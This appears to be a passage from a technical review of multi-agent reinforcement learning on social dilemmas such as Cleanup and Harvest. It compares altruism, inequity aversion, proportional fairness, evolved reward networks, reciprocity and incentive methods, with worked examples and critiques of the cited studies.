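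The target can even discourage cooperation. In the example with three full-time cleaners and four harvesters, the cleaners earn nothing while the harvesters earn a lot, so each cleaner is at 90°. A cleaner with a target of 45° therefore receives the largest possible penalty for doing the group's most useful work, while one with a target of 90° receives none. The same applies to an agent in Harvest that leaves the last apple, which a rival then eats.

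A whole group can never reach a target above 45°. At 67.5°, every agent wants the others to earn about 2.4 times as much as it does, which cannot be true of everyone at once. Each agent therefore always has a reason to hold back or to help the others. This pressure can make agents hold back too much. In SocialJax's open Harvest, the altruists left about 38 apples standing and had a return of 255, while agents trained on a common reward left about 24 and had a return of 420.

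The evidence against 45° is slightly weaker than it appears, because both teams chose the strength w by testing altruistic agents and then used the same value for the other targets. A different strength might suit 45° better. The results also cover only this formula, not every way of caring equally about oneself and others. Wei and colleagues, who combine altruism with a preference for fairness, note that most work on SVO uses a weighted sum of rewards. In a group of seven, giving equal weight to one's own reward and the others' average is the same as reward exchange with s = 0.5, or a ratio of about 0.17. SocialJax did not test that ratio, but at 0.25 the Cleanup return was 1,260, compared with 51 for agents that aimed for equality.

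### Attainable cooperation and self-interest

Training a group on a common reward replaces the social dilemma with a teamwork problem. The game still rewards each agent for the apples it eats, but no agent learns from its own reward alone. SocialJax reports a common-reward return of 970 in Cleanup, which shows that learning agents can find a way to collect that many apples. Because none of these agents was trained to be self-interested, the result does not show that self-interested agents learn to cooperate.

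The same agents scored higher with partial exchange (1,780) than with common reward, so a common-reward score is only a lower limit on the most a group could achieve. A new method that "matches common reward" may still score well below what the game allows.

Willis and colleagues draw a related distinction between preferences and contracts. A built-in prosocial preference adds a reward that doesn't come from the game, and a self-interested agent might have no reason to adopt one. In their version of reward exchange, agents agree before the game to hand over part of the reward they earn in it. The agents remain selfish, but cooperating now earns them the most reward.

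Such a contract needs someone to enforce it. In the learning experiments, the researchers imposed the exchange, so no agent had to decide whether to join. That decision can also be a dilemma. In the example with three cleaners, a harvester that exchanges rewards at s = 0.25 ends up with a reward worth about 156 apples. If it could stay outside the agreement while the other six kept the river clean, it would keep the full reward for the 250 apples it ate.

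## Equal rewards and fair rewards

Without a contract to share rewards, a full-time cleaner can make a large harvest possible and earn nothing from it. Suppose four agents play Cleanup and can divide the work in any of the following ways. The numbers are illustrative and assume that taking turns reduces the harvest somewhat, because agents spend more time walking between the river and the orchard.

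| Arrangement | Main cleaner's return | Return of each other agent | Total | Equality score | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent always cleans | 0 | 300 | 900 | 0.75 | 0 |
| One agent does most of the cleaning | 150 | 230 | 840 | 0.93 | 207 |
| All four take equal turns | 200 | 200 | 800 | 1 | 200 |
| Nobody cleans | 10 | 10 | 40 | 1 | 10 |

The most efficient arrangement, with the largest total reward, is for one agent to always clean. The equality score is low for that arrangement, but it is the same whether the agents take turns cleaning or never clean.

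Proportional fairness compares percentage gains and losses. If the group switched from the second arrangement to equal turns, the main cleaner would gain 33% and the other three would lose 13% each, a total of 39%. If it switched to a full-time cleaner, the cleaner would lose 100% and the others would gain 30% each, a total of 91%. The losses outweigh the gains in both cases, so the second arrangement is proportionally fair. It also has the highest product of returns. The last column shows the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product and is measured in apples.

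Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, judge groups by a family of measures called α-fairness, which includes both efficiency and proportional fairness. With f in place of the usual α, which already stands for envy, the measure is:

U = Σᵢ Rᵢ^(1−f) / (1 − f), or Σᵢ log Rᵢ when f = 1

At f = 0, this is the total return. At f = 1, it ranks arrangements by the product of returns, and as f grows very large, only the worst-off agent's return matters. In the example, the first arrangement ranks highest at f = 0, the second at f = 1, and the third when f is very large. The group in which nobody cleans does not rank highest at any of these three settings.

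### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues trained agents to value both the size of the rewards and how evenly they are divided. Their manuscript has a 2022 conference header but appeared online only in July 2026. For two agents, the utility function is:

Uᵢ = [(1 − k) Rᵢ^ρ + k Rⱼ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As before, k is the weight on the partner. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how much inequality matters. At ρ = 1 the formula is the plain weighted average used for prosocial agents, and lower values make unequal outcomes less attractive. According to the paper's text, agents ignore inequality at ρ = 0, but in the formula this happens at ρ = 1. R is the discounted reward from the current step onwards, so agents learn from the rewards that follow an action, whereas inequity-averse agents learn from recent earnings.

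In Cleanup, the researchers used k = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2. The table shows how an agent with these settings values different divisions of 10 apples:

| Own apples | Partner's apples | Utility without fairness (ρ = 1) | Utility with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.02 |

This agent would give its partner everything if it had no fairness term. The term makes it avoid any division that leaves one of them with nothing, though it still prefers its partner to have more. It also prefers larger rewards when both agents earn the same amount. Its utility is 1 if both earn 1 apple and 5 if both earn 5.

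Wei and colleagues compared pairs of these agents with three other types in the harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam fails half the time. They ran each type ten times and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode on average.

| Agents | Runs in which both cleaned | Collective return per step | Equality | Uses of the cleaning beam per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
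| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Average group reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The equality score here is rescaled to be 0 when one agent gets all the reward, so it is not comparable with scores from other studies. For two agents, the selfish agents' score of 0.34 means the poorer agent earned about 17% of the reward.

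In every selfish run, one agent cleaned and the other mostly ate. The payoffs in the earlier two-agent example predicted this arrangement but also suggested it would break down if the beam failed half the time. The arrangement held, probably because cleaning takes less time on this map, so the cleaner also has time to eat.

Inequity aversion made rewards more equal without increasing the amount of cleaning. Wei and colleagues explain that the free-rider left some apples for its partner instead of helping at the river. Agents trained on the average group reward cleaned almost as much as the agents with both altruism and fairness, but one agent did all the cleaning and the pair earned 42% less.

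The researchers also varied the two parts of the utility function, altruism and concern for fairness, separately in Cleanup. More altruism led the pair to clean more, although extreme altruism made both the rewards and the work much less equal. More concern for fairness left the total amount of cleaning about the same but spread it more evenly between the two agents.

In Harvest, fairness mattered less:

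| Agents | Collective return per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Average group reward | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Selfish | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.43 | 0.93 |

The selfish pair had the most equal rewards, even though it had almost emptied the orchard by the end of the episode. A separate test with five agents varied only the concern for fairness. The results hardly changed until that concern became extreme, and even then the group did not fully avoid over-harvesting.

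### Do these results contradict the 2018 claims?

Hughes and colleagues reported large gains from inequity aversion in both games, while Wei and colleagues found almost none. The studies differ in several ways that make Wei and colleagues' result a weak test of the original claims.

One problem is measuring success by whether every agent cleans. Hughes and colleagues never claimed that every agent would, and in the successful 2018 Cleanup groups, two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. Collective return is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the inequity-averse pairs did only slightly better than selfish pairs (0.14 compared with 0.12), and results varied widely between runs.

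Wei and colleagues also used pairs of agents instead of groups of five, and a related but different learning algorithm. They describe a search for the best k and ρ for their own agents, but no similar search for the guilt and envy weights. They say the inequity-averse agents compared rewards at the previous step. If those agents did not use smoothed rewards, a guilt weight that worked in 2018 would have been far too weak.

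Wei and colleagues used the same random seed for every method in the Harvest comparison, so they appear to have trained each method only once. A difference as small as that between 0.43 and 0.49 could easily be due to chance.

The results show that inequity aversion may need further tuning to work with a new group size and algorithm, and that agents can reduce inequality without doing any more for the group. They do not show that the 2018 findings were wrong.

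### Training for proportional fairness

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, built proportional fairness into the training objective. Each agent maximizes:

Jᵢ = log Vᵢ + q Σ log Vⱼ

V is an agent's expected discounted return, and the sum runs over the other agents. The weight q works like the exchange ratio in SocialJax but applies to the logarithms of returns. At q = 1, all agents have the same objective.

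The logarithm gives more weight to agents that earn little. One more apple raises the logarithm by 0.69 for an agent that has one apple, but by only 0.01 for an agent that has a hundred. In training, this means dividing an action's effect on each agent by that agent's expected return. If a cleaner expects 5 apples and a harvester expects 100, an extra apple for the cleaner counts 20 times as much as one for the harvester.

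Xu and colleagues work out how large q must be for mutual cooperation to be stable in a two-player dilemma. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. If T is larger than R, the condition is:

q ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S)

The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma has S = 0, and zero has no logarithm. Adding 1 to every payoff gives T = 5, R = 4 and S = 1, and cooperation is then stable if q is at least 0.16. With a plain weighted sum of the two payoffs, q must be at least 0.33, so the logarithms make cooperation stable with about half as much concern for the partner.

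This advantage depends on the constant added to the payoffs. If every payoff rises by 10 instead of 1, the logarithmic rule requires q = 0.28, while the plain sum still requires 0.33. A designer who uses logarithms therefore has to decide what counts as zero. The designer also cannot apply them directly when fines make returns negative.

In Cleanup, a group of seven agents trained on this objective with q = 1 collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and all seven ate similar amounts. When agents were trained to maximize the total reward instead, the group collected only about 40. Two of them learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8.

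Agents that aimed only to maximize the total reward therefore failed to do so. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the common reward, which can make it hard to tell how much each agent contributed. The logarithm reduces the influence of agents that already earn a lot, so an agent with little reward can learn more easily from its own successes.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. Training lasted only 300,000 steps, and each episode lasted 100 steps instead of the usual 1,000. Guo and colleagues got good results from a common reward in the same software, so it does not always fail. Xu and colleagues point out that apples were so plentiful that seven agents had little reason to compete. They also did not compare their method with inequity aversion.

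When the researchers varied q, agents collected the most apples at q = 0.7. Agents with full concern for the others (q = 1) had the lowest harvest and the least equal rewards. The harvest also fell at q = 0.2, when agents had less reason to clean. SocialJax showed a similar pattern in Cleanup, where partial reward exchange did better than a common reward.

### When an agent's interests conflict with the group's

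Kim and Sycara left the rewards unchanged and altered how agents learn from them. At each training update, an agent computes two directions for adjusting its policy, one that would increase its own return and one that would increase the group's average. If the directions are compatible, the agent follows a weighted mix of both. If they conflict, an agent that expects to earn less than the average follows the direction that helps itself, after removing the part that would harm the group. An agent that expects to earn more follows the direction that helps the group, after removing the part that would reduce its own return.

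Suppose a policy has just two adjustable settings, how much the agent cleans and how efficiently it picks apples:

| | Change in cleaning | Change in picking |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction for the agent | −2 | +1 |
| Best direction for the group | +2 | +1 |
| Update if the agent is behind | −0.8 | +1.6 |
| Update if the agent is ahead | +0.8 | +1.6 |

The first two directions conflict because their dot product, −4 + 1 = −3, is negative. Both updates improve picking, which benefits everyone. The agent that is behind also cleans a little less, while the agent that is ahead cleans a little more.

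Kim and Sycara prove that updates of this kind, if small enough, don't reduce the agent's own return or the group's average. If conflicts keep recurring, the gap between each agent's return and the average eventually disappears, so all agents end up with the same return. However, the proof considers each agent's update separately, and in the games all agents learn at the same time. Kim and Sycara also acknowledge that conflicts may not keep recurring in practice.

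They tested the method in four-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest, with four runs each. Some agents always started near the apples and others further away. The equality scores below are one minus the Gini coefficients in the paper:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Average group reward | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Selfish | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Conflict-aware updates | 0.78 | 0.91 |

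In Cleanup, training on the group's average reward led to the hard case from the start of this section, in which one agent ate most of the apples while another spent most of its time cleaning. Conflict-aware updates achieved a similar average return but divided it much more evenly, so the worst-off agent earned more than under any other method.

In Harvest, the inequity-averse agents had the most equal rewards by a narrow margin, but their returns were poor. Conflict-aware agents had the highest average return, and their rewards were almost as equal. As in Wei and colleagues' study, the results may understate how well inequity aversion can work, because the formula Kim and Sycara give for it compares immediate rewards without smoothing.

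### When agents are not alike

The Harvest experiment with unequal apple values showed that comparing rewards can mislead when agents differ. In an asymmetric dilemma, at least two agents get different rewards from the same kind of outcome, such as everyone cooperating. Demir and colleagues cite several experiments in which people cooperated less often when their payoffs were unequal.

They illustrate the problem with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Normalisation rescales each prisoner's result so that 0 is the longest sentence that prisoner could get and 1 is the shortest.

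| Outcome | Sentences in years (first, second) | Gap in years | Normalised results (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only the second defects | 3, 5 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Only the first defects | 0, 8 | 8 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | 2, 7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 |

The second prisoner is always worse off than the first, even after betraying a partner who cooperated, but betrayal narrows the gap from five years to two. An envy weight of 1 therefore raises the benefit of defecting against a cooperator from one year to four, so inequity aversion makes cooperation harder in this case.

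After normalisation, a prisoner who defects alone gets a higher reward than the other, and the two get equal rewards if both cooperate or both defect. Normalisation removes a misleading reason to defect, but the agents still need the game's own rewards to tell mutual cooperation from mutual defection.

Demir and colleagues apply the same idea to smoothed rewards in games with many steps:

êᵢ = (eᵢ − lowest eᵢ so far) / (highest eᵢ so far − lowest eᵢ so far)

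In their Harvest experiment, apples are worth 0.5 to five of the ten agents and 1.5 to the other five. Suppose all ten harvest in the same way, so that the low-reward agents have a smoothed reward of 0.5 and the high-reward agents 1.5. Each low-reward agent is then 1 behind five of the nine other agents. With the researchers' envy weight of 3, it loses 3 × 5/9, or about 1.7 reward per step, which is more than three of its apples are worth. If the low-reward agents' smoothed rewards have so far ranged from 0 to 1, and the high-reward agents' from 0 to 3, every agent has a normalised reward of 0.5 and comparing these normalised rewards gives no penalty.

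However, normalisation could hide a real disadvantage. A full-time cleaner whose smoothed reward has peaked at 1 gets the top score whenever it returns to 1, even if the harvesters regularly reach 5. Demir and colleagues did not test Cleanup, where this problem seems most likely to arise.

They also multiplied the strength of each agent's social preferences by a number that depends on its type, so that agents with more influence on the group have a stronger reason to cooperate. In Harvest with inequity aversion, this number was 6 for high-reward agents and 4 for low-reward agents. Agents also no longer need to know what all the others earn at every step. Each agent learns the current rewards of the agents it can see, and copies from them their most recent information about the rest. The method still depends on agents reporting honestly.

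The researchers tested these changes together in Harvest and in Coins, a two-player game. Coins come in two colours, one for each agent. In the standard version, an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2. Agents that take every coin they can reach therefore earn nothing on average, because half the coins they take cancel out the gains from all of them. Ten runs of each method produced the following results:

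| Game | Difference between agents | Existing methods | With all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Value of coins | Inequity aversion led to some cooperation; SVO helped little | Inequity-averse agents took only their own coins; SVO also led to more cooperation |
| Coins | Taking a rival's coin makes only one agent's own colour appear for a while | Better than selfish learning | Faster and fuller cooperation |
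| Harvest | Value of apples | Low-reward agents gave up or targeted high-reward agents | Higher returns and no targeting |
| Harvest | Reach of the time-out beam | Inequity aversion widened the differences between types | Fewer time-outs and similar returns for both types |

These results support the claim that raw equality can be harmful when agents differ. They do not show how much each change contributed, because the researchers changed three things at once and set the extra weights by hand.

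### Should a fair system remove an advantage?

Normalisation allows some agents to earn more than others, as long as each one is cooperating. Kim and Sycara instead treat unequal opportunity as something agents should correct. In their Unfair Coins game, 15 of every 16 coins are green and one is red. If each agent takes only its own colour, both are cooperating fully, but the green agent earns 15 times as much as the red one.

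The green agent can share its advantage by letting the red agent take some green coins. Each one gives the red agent 1, but the green agent misses out on 1 and loses another 2 under the game's rules. For every 16 coins, different aims therefore lead to different divisions:

| Aim | Green coins taken by the red agent | Green agent earns | Red agent earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
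| Proportional fairness | 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Equal rewards | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

These figures are calculated from the rules, not measured in an experiment. Full equality reduces the total reward by almost half, while proportional fairness triples the red agent's reward and reduces the total by about half as much. In the experiment, conflict-aware updates led to nearly identical returns for the two agents and gave the worse-off agent a higher return than any other method did.

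Whether this is a better outcome depends on why the agents differ. If the colours represent where two people happened to be born, there is a good case for sharing. If they represent two robots working for the same owner, giving up seven coins to equalize their scores would achieve nothing useful. The designer can train agents for either aim, but has to choose between them.

### When equality is a useful signal

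A gap in rewards is most informative when agents have similar opportunities and one of them gains by leaving the work to others. As with guilt, the easiest way to close the gap also has to help the group. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can narrow the gap by leaving a few apples uneaten, but it helps the group only if it takes a turn cleaning the river.

Equality is a poor signal when everyone is defecting, as with the selfish pair in Harvest. It is also misleading when agents differ in ways unrelated to cooperation, or when the group benefits from specialists. A designer who uses it in these cases also needs to check the total return and the worst-off agent's return, which would both be low if the agents were equal only because they were all doing badly.

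Specialists can equalize their rewards without taking turns. In the four-agent example, the full-time cleaner could stay at the river while each harvester handed over 75 of its 300 apples. All four would then have 225, more than the 200 they would get by taking turns. Kim and Sycara would still count this as unfair because they measure only what agents earn directly from the game, not what others give them. That is reasonable if the gift exists only in the training reward, as it often does in these experiments, but less so if the cleaner really receives the apples and ends up with as many as everyone else.

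## Whether cooperative agents hold up among selfish ones

A selfish harvester would not give a cleaner any apples but would still benefit from the clean river. Most of the experiments so far avoided this problem by giving every agent the same cooperative reward. Outside an experiment, agents may have to deal with others that have different designers and aims.

### The exploitation argument

The case against cooperative preferences has four steps:

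1. In a social dilemma, a preference that makes an agent cooperate lowers what that agent earns from the game.
2. A selfish agent in the same group gets the benefits without the cost, so it earns more.
3. Whatever earns more spreads. Selection copies successful agents, and designers who want their own agent to do well choose selfish rewards.
4. Cooperative preferences therefore disappear, even though every agent would earn more if they all had them.

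Several earlier results fit this argument. In the 2018 experiments, guilt worked only when most of the group felt it, and one selfish agent could do severe damage on SocialJax's open map. Wu notes that the altruists in McKee and colleagues' mixed populations effectively subsidized their selfish partners. But the argument relies on conditions that don't always hold.

Cooperating does not always leave an agent worse off. In the earlier two-agent example of Cleanup, the only cleaner earned far more by cleaning than it would have by stopping. In a Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent can lead a selfish partner to hunt, and both then earn more. Cooperating is more likely to leave an agent worse off in a large group.

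The second step compares agents in the same group, but selection can also compare agents in different groups. Suppose each cleaner in a group of five adds 30 apples to the harvest, which all five share equally, and gives up 10 apples it could have picked. The table shows how much an agent gains or loses compared with a group where nobody cleans:

| Other agents cleaning | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
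| It cleans | −4 | 8 | 20 |
| It does not clean | 0 | 12 | 24 |

An agent always earns 4 more apples by not cleaning. If groups form at random, cleaners and free-riders have the same number of cleaning partners on average, so cleaners earn less and selection removes them. But an agent earns 6 more apples for each extra cleaning partner. If cleaners average at least 0.7 more cleaning partners than free-riders, they earn more overall, though still less than any free-rider in their own group.

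The third step depends on who chooses the rewards. A company that supplies every agent in a group benefits from the group's total, so it has no reason to make its agents selfish, but a company that supplies only one agent in five may well have a reason to. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* describes an intermediate case, in which a maker of self-driving cars does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so they would have to do well in both situations.

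### Letting preferences evolve

Hughes and colleagues set the strength of guilt and envy by hand, so they did not test whether such preferences could emerge without a designer. Wang and colleagues tested this by combining fast learning with slow selection.

A population of 50 agents trained on Harvest and Cleanup, with five drawn for each episode. Each agent learned its behaviour from apples, fines and an intrinsic reward, which a very small neural network calculated from the recent rewards of all five players. This reward network changed only through selection, which copied the networks of successful agents and made small random changes to them. Success was measured as apples minus fines, so a reward network could spread only if it helped agents raise that score.

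The researchers compared random groups with assortative ones, which grouped agents with similar records of cooperation. In Cleanup, the record was the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in the last episode. In Harvest, it was how far the agent's return was below the group's average, so an agent that was bad at picking apples would also have counted as cooperative.

In another condition, groups formed at random but all five agents used the same reward network, drawn from a separate population of such networks. Selection favoured reward networks that produced a high total for the group, but still favoured behaviour that earned the individual agent more.

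| Groups | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Total return near 0 | Total return near 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| Assortative | None | No improvement | No improvement |
| Assortative | One per agent | High return | High return |
| Random | One shared by the group | High return | High return |

The high returns were similar to those of the inequity-averse agents from 2018. Assortative grouping did not help without a reward network, probably because a selfish learner still gains by defecting even when its partners cooperate. Agents needed both cooperative partners and a motive that made cooperation rewarding while they learned.

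The shared networks evolved differently in the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to value other agents' rewards. In Harvest, the network combined two large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a more complex preference that may have helped to stop others from over-harvesting. This fits the earlier finding that the two games favour different preferences.

Wang and colleagues' variant that compares predicted rewards usually did worse and was less stable, probably because the network helps little until the agents can predict their rewards well.

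The experiment shows that selection can find useful social preferences without anyone setting their strength by hand. It is weaker evidence against the exploitation argument, because both successful methods protected cooperators from selfish agents. Assortative grouping relied on a measure of cooperation that the researchers supplied and agents could not fake. With a shared network, an agent with a selfish reward never played beside one with a cooperative reward.

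Random groups with individual reward networks were the fairest test of the argument, because selfish agents' preferences could spread at their partners' expense. In these groups, cooperation failed in Cleanup, as predicted. The moderate gain in Harvest is a partial exception, although those agents also fined one another more often.

Wang and colleagues compare the shared network to a cultural norm that spreads because the groups that hold it do well. The comparison may fit a community that can impose a norm on its members, but it does not explain how the norm would survive if members could secretly drop it. Like inequity aversion, the method requires agents to know one another's rewards.

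### Training partners and strangers

Even a group with no selfish members may rely on habits that work only among the agents that trained together. Suppose two of seven agents in Clean Up learn to clean, and the other five learn to rely on them. Each test group then consists of four agents drawn at random from this population, with repeats allowed, and three unfamiliar agents that never clean. About 26% of these groups would have no cleaner, and only about 32% would have two or more.

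Melting Pot tests for this weakness by placing agents among pre-trained partners they did not encounter in training. The agents cannot learn any further during the test. The score is their average return, excluding what their partners earn.

Some tests place a few tested agents among strangers, while others add a few strangers to a mostly familiar group. A "universalization" test fills the group with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

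The 2021 study trained selfish and prosocial versions of three learning algorithms. The prosocial agents had a common reward. These are the Clean Up results for V-MPO, the algorithm with the best average score across the collection:

| Group of seven | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agents that trained together | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Seven copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Three tested agents, four strangers that nearly always clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
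| Four tested agents, three free-riders | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Three tested agents, four strangers that alternate, cleaning first | 137.7 | 185.1 |
| Three tested agents, four strangers that alternate, eating first | 93.9 | 159.3 |
| Six tested agents, one stranger that cleans if another agent does | 65.8 | 250.5 |

The prosocial agents depended heavily on a division of labour. Their return fell from 188.6 to 13.5 when copies of the same agent filled all seven places, because no apples grow if every agent harvests, and nobody eats them if every agent cleans.

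Free-riders also hurt prosocial agents badly. With three free-riders in the group, each prosocial agent earned only 28.4. But selfish agents grouped with three free-riders earned nothing, because nobody cleaned, and this was true even of a selfish agent trained specifically for this test. Prosocial agents are therefore the better choice for a designer choosing between the two types for this group. The exploitation argument could still hold, because the free-riders may have earned much more than the prosocial agents, in which case selection within the group would favour free-riding.

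The selfish agents were surprisingly poor at exploiting others. When four agents they hadn't trained with did the cleaning, they earned less than the prosocial agents did. Much more reward was available, since a selfish agent that had trained with those four earned 722.6. Selfish groups in Clean Up produce almost no apples, so the selfish agents probably had little practice at picking them. A cooperative group could therefore look safe in a single test but still be vulnerable to selfish agents that keep learning.

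The prosocial advantage did not hold for every algorithm. With OPRE, an algorithm designed for multi-agent games, selfish agents did better than prosocial ones alongside the constant cleaners and in both tests with alternating strangers.

The Commons Harvest tests use groups of sixteen. In most of them, the strangers over-harvest and often fire the time-out beam. The V-MPO agents scored as follows:

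| Map | Group | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The agents that trained together | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Open | 14 tested agents, 2 aggressive strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Open | 10 tested agents, 6 aggressive strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Closed | The agents that trained together | 99.4 | 26.1 |
| Closed | 4 tested agents, 12 aggressive strangers | 81.2 | 4.7 |
| Partnership | The agents that trained together | 21.1 | 45.3 |
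| Partnership | 14 tested agents, 2 aggressive strangers | 24.8 | 49.5 |
| Partnership | 8 tested agents, 8 "good partners" | 28.3 | 12.5 |

On the open map, two aggressive strangers among sixteen agents cut the prosocial agents' return by more than 60%. The prosocial agents still did better than selfish agents in the same position, but with six aggressive strangers they did slightly worse than selfish agents.

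The closed map favoured selfish agents in every test. They earned about six times as much there as on the open map, which suggests that many had learned to guard a room, unlike the selfish agents in SocialJax. Prosocial agents did poorly even among themselves, so exploitation by strangers cannot be the main reason for their poor results. An agent that benefits equally from everyone's apples has less reason to keep others out of a room.

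The "good partners" on the partnership map each guard one entrance and keep to their own half of a room. The designers trained them to do this by penalizing them for crossing an invisible line down the middle. Prosocial agents did worse than selfish agents when paired with these partners, so caring about others does not ensure that an agent can work with a helpful stranger.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers trained each version once per game and did not tune the algorithms, so small differences between them mean little. Their more lasting conclusion is that good agents would have to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

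### Cooperating with those who cooperate

The main reply to the exploitation argument is to use agents that cooperate only when others do. The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies its partner's previous move.

With the payoffs from the start of the report, ten rounds between different players give these totals:

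| Player | Against tit-for-tat | Against a player that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defects | 13 | 10 |

A defector exploits tit-for-tat once and then earns 1 point per round. Against a defector, tit-for-tat earns one point less than another defector would, but against a tit-for-tat player it earns 17 more. If players meet at random, tit-for-tat does better than always defecting once more than about 6% of partners use it. Conditional cooperation can therefore spread without cooperators being grouped together, as long as a few players already practise it. In any mix of defectors and players who always cooperate, by contrast, the defectors earn more.

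Harvest and Cleanup have no single move to copy. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents to match how helpful another agent had been over a period of time. Each group had one selfish agent, the "innovator", and four "imitators". An imitator learned from the game's reward plus an intrinsic reward:

intrinsic reward = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

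Niceness is a running total that fades with time. In one version, the researchers defined it by hand, and in Cleanup it counted the waste an agent had recently removed. If the innovator's total is 8 and an imitator's is 3, the imitator's penalty is 25 before rescaling. If the imitator cleans until its total reaches 7, the penalty falls to 1. If the innovator then stops cleaning and its total falls to 2, the penalty is 25 again, so the imitator has a reason to stop too.

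For Harvest, Eccles and colleagues scored each apple an agent ate by the number of other apples nearby, up to three, and added up the scores. This measure is rough because an agent that eats nothing scores zero, the same as one that eats only endangered apples (those with no others nearby).

In the other version, a neural network learned what counts as nice. It estimated how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's future reward, compared with what the innovator normally did in that situation. This requires no definition of cooperation, but the imitator has to know what the innovator observes and does, and both agents must have the same abilities and rewards. Neither version requires access to other agents' rewards.

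Both versions greatly increased cleaning and collective return in Cleanup. In a typical episode with the learned measure, the innovator went to the river from time to time and several imitators followed. The selfish innovator had learned that it would get more apples by leading the cleaning than by waiting for others to clean.

In Harvest, the groups first learned to over-harvest and then recovered. The group with the hand-made measure recovered faster and did better. The group with the learned measure still came fairly close to exhausting the apples.

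Eccles and colleagues then took an innovator that had learned to clean and trained several copies of it together, without imitators. Cleaning and collective return quickly fell. The innovator had cooperated because doing so raised its own reward, and it stopped when the other agents no longer responded. Reciprocity therefore works well against selfish partners, but only while enough agents reciprocate.

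The experiment addresses only part of the exploitation argument. Four of the five agents were imitators by design, and all four watched the same innovator. A second selfish agent that nobody imitated could free-ride on the whole group. The experiment also did not test whether an imitator would earn more by becoming selfish.

Reciprocity can also fail among strangers. Some of the Melting Pot partners clean only when at least two others are cleaning. Two cleaners are usually most efficient in that game, so an agent that sees three may sensibly go back to the orchard. The conditional partner then leaves too, and only one cleaner remains. An agent that never forgives defection also does badly with partners that take turns but start by eating, because it mistakes their first turn for free-riding.

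A group also needs to direct its response at the right agent. A cleaner that stops work to punish one free-rider reduces the supply of apples for everyone. Reputation can help. In Wu's version of Harvest, agents form opinions of the agents they see and average these with their neighbours' opinions, without needing to know what others earn. But each agent's own reputation counts directly towards its training reward, so the higher harvest described earlier does not show that selfish agents would care about their reputation.

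### Paying and punishing

Agents can also change what a selfish partner gains by cooperating. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) lets each agent learn when to reward others. In its simplest game, one agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if a second agent pulls a lever and loses 1. If the first agent gives the second 2, they end up with 8 and 1 instead of nothing. An ordinary learner struggles to discover this because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after further training. Yang and colleagues' agents therefore wait until the recipients have learned from the rewards, play again, and adjust the rewards according to what they themselves now earn, minus what they gave away. In Cleanup, these agents found a nearly optimal division of labour. An agent needs to observe the others' actions to decide whom to reward, and it also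 needs a model of how they learn to work out how much to give. It can estimate that model from their observations, actions and rewards.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave agents a public record of punishment. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another with a beam, the record shows whether it did so and what it saw. Each agent uses the record to learn which behaviour the group disapproves of, and gets an intrinsic reward for punishing accordingly. Early patterns of punishment that arise by chance therefore grow into shared norms. In two games that require collective action, these norms reduced free-riding, helped agents cooperate in the same way, and raised their returns. Agents need to observe all acts of punishment, but not one another's rewards. The method can also strengthen a norm that is worse for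 the group than some alternative.

Agents give up something when they reward or punish others, so selfish agents could exploit those that do. Every harvester benefits when someone rewards the cleaners, but each would prefer that another harvester do it. Yang and colleagues' agents largely avoid this problem in their experiments because they learn to give rewards only when they expect to benefit. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents have a built-in motive to punish, which a selfish designer might leave out.

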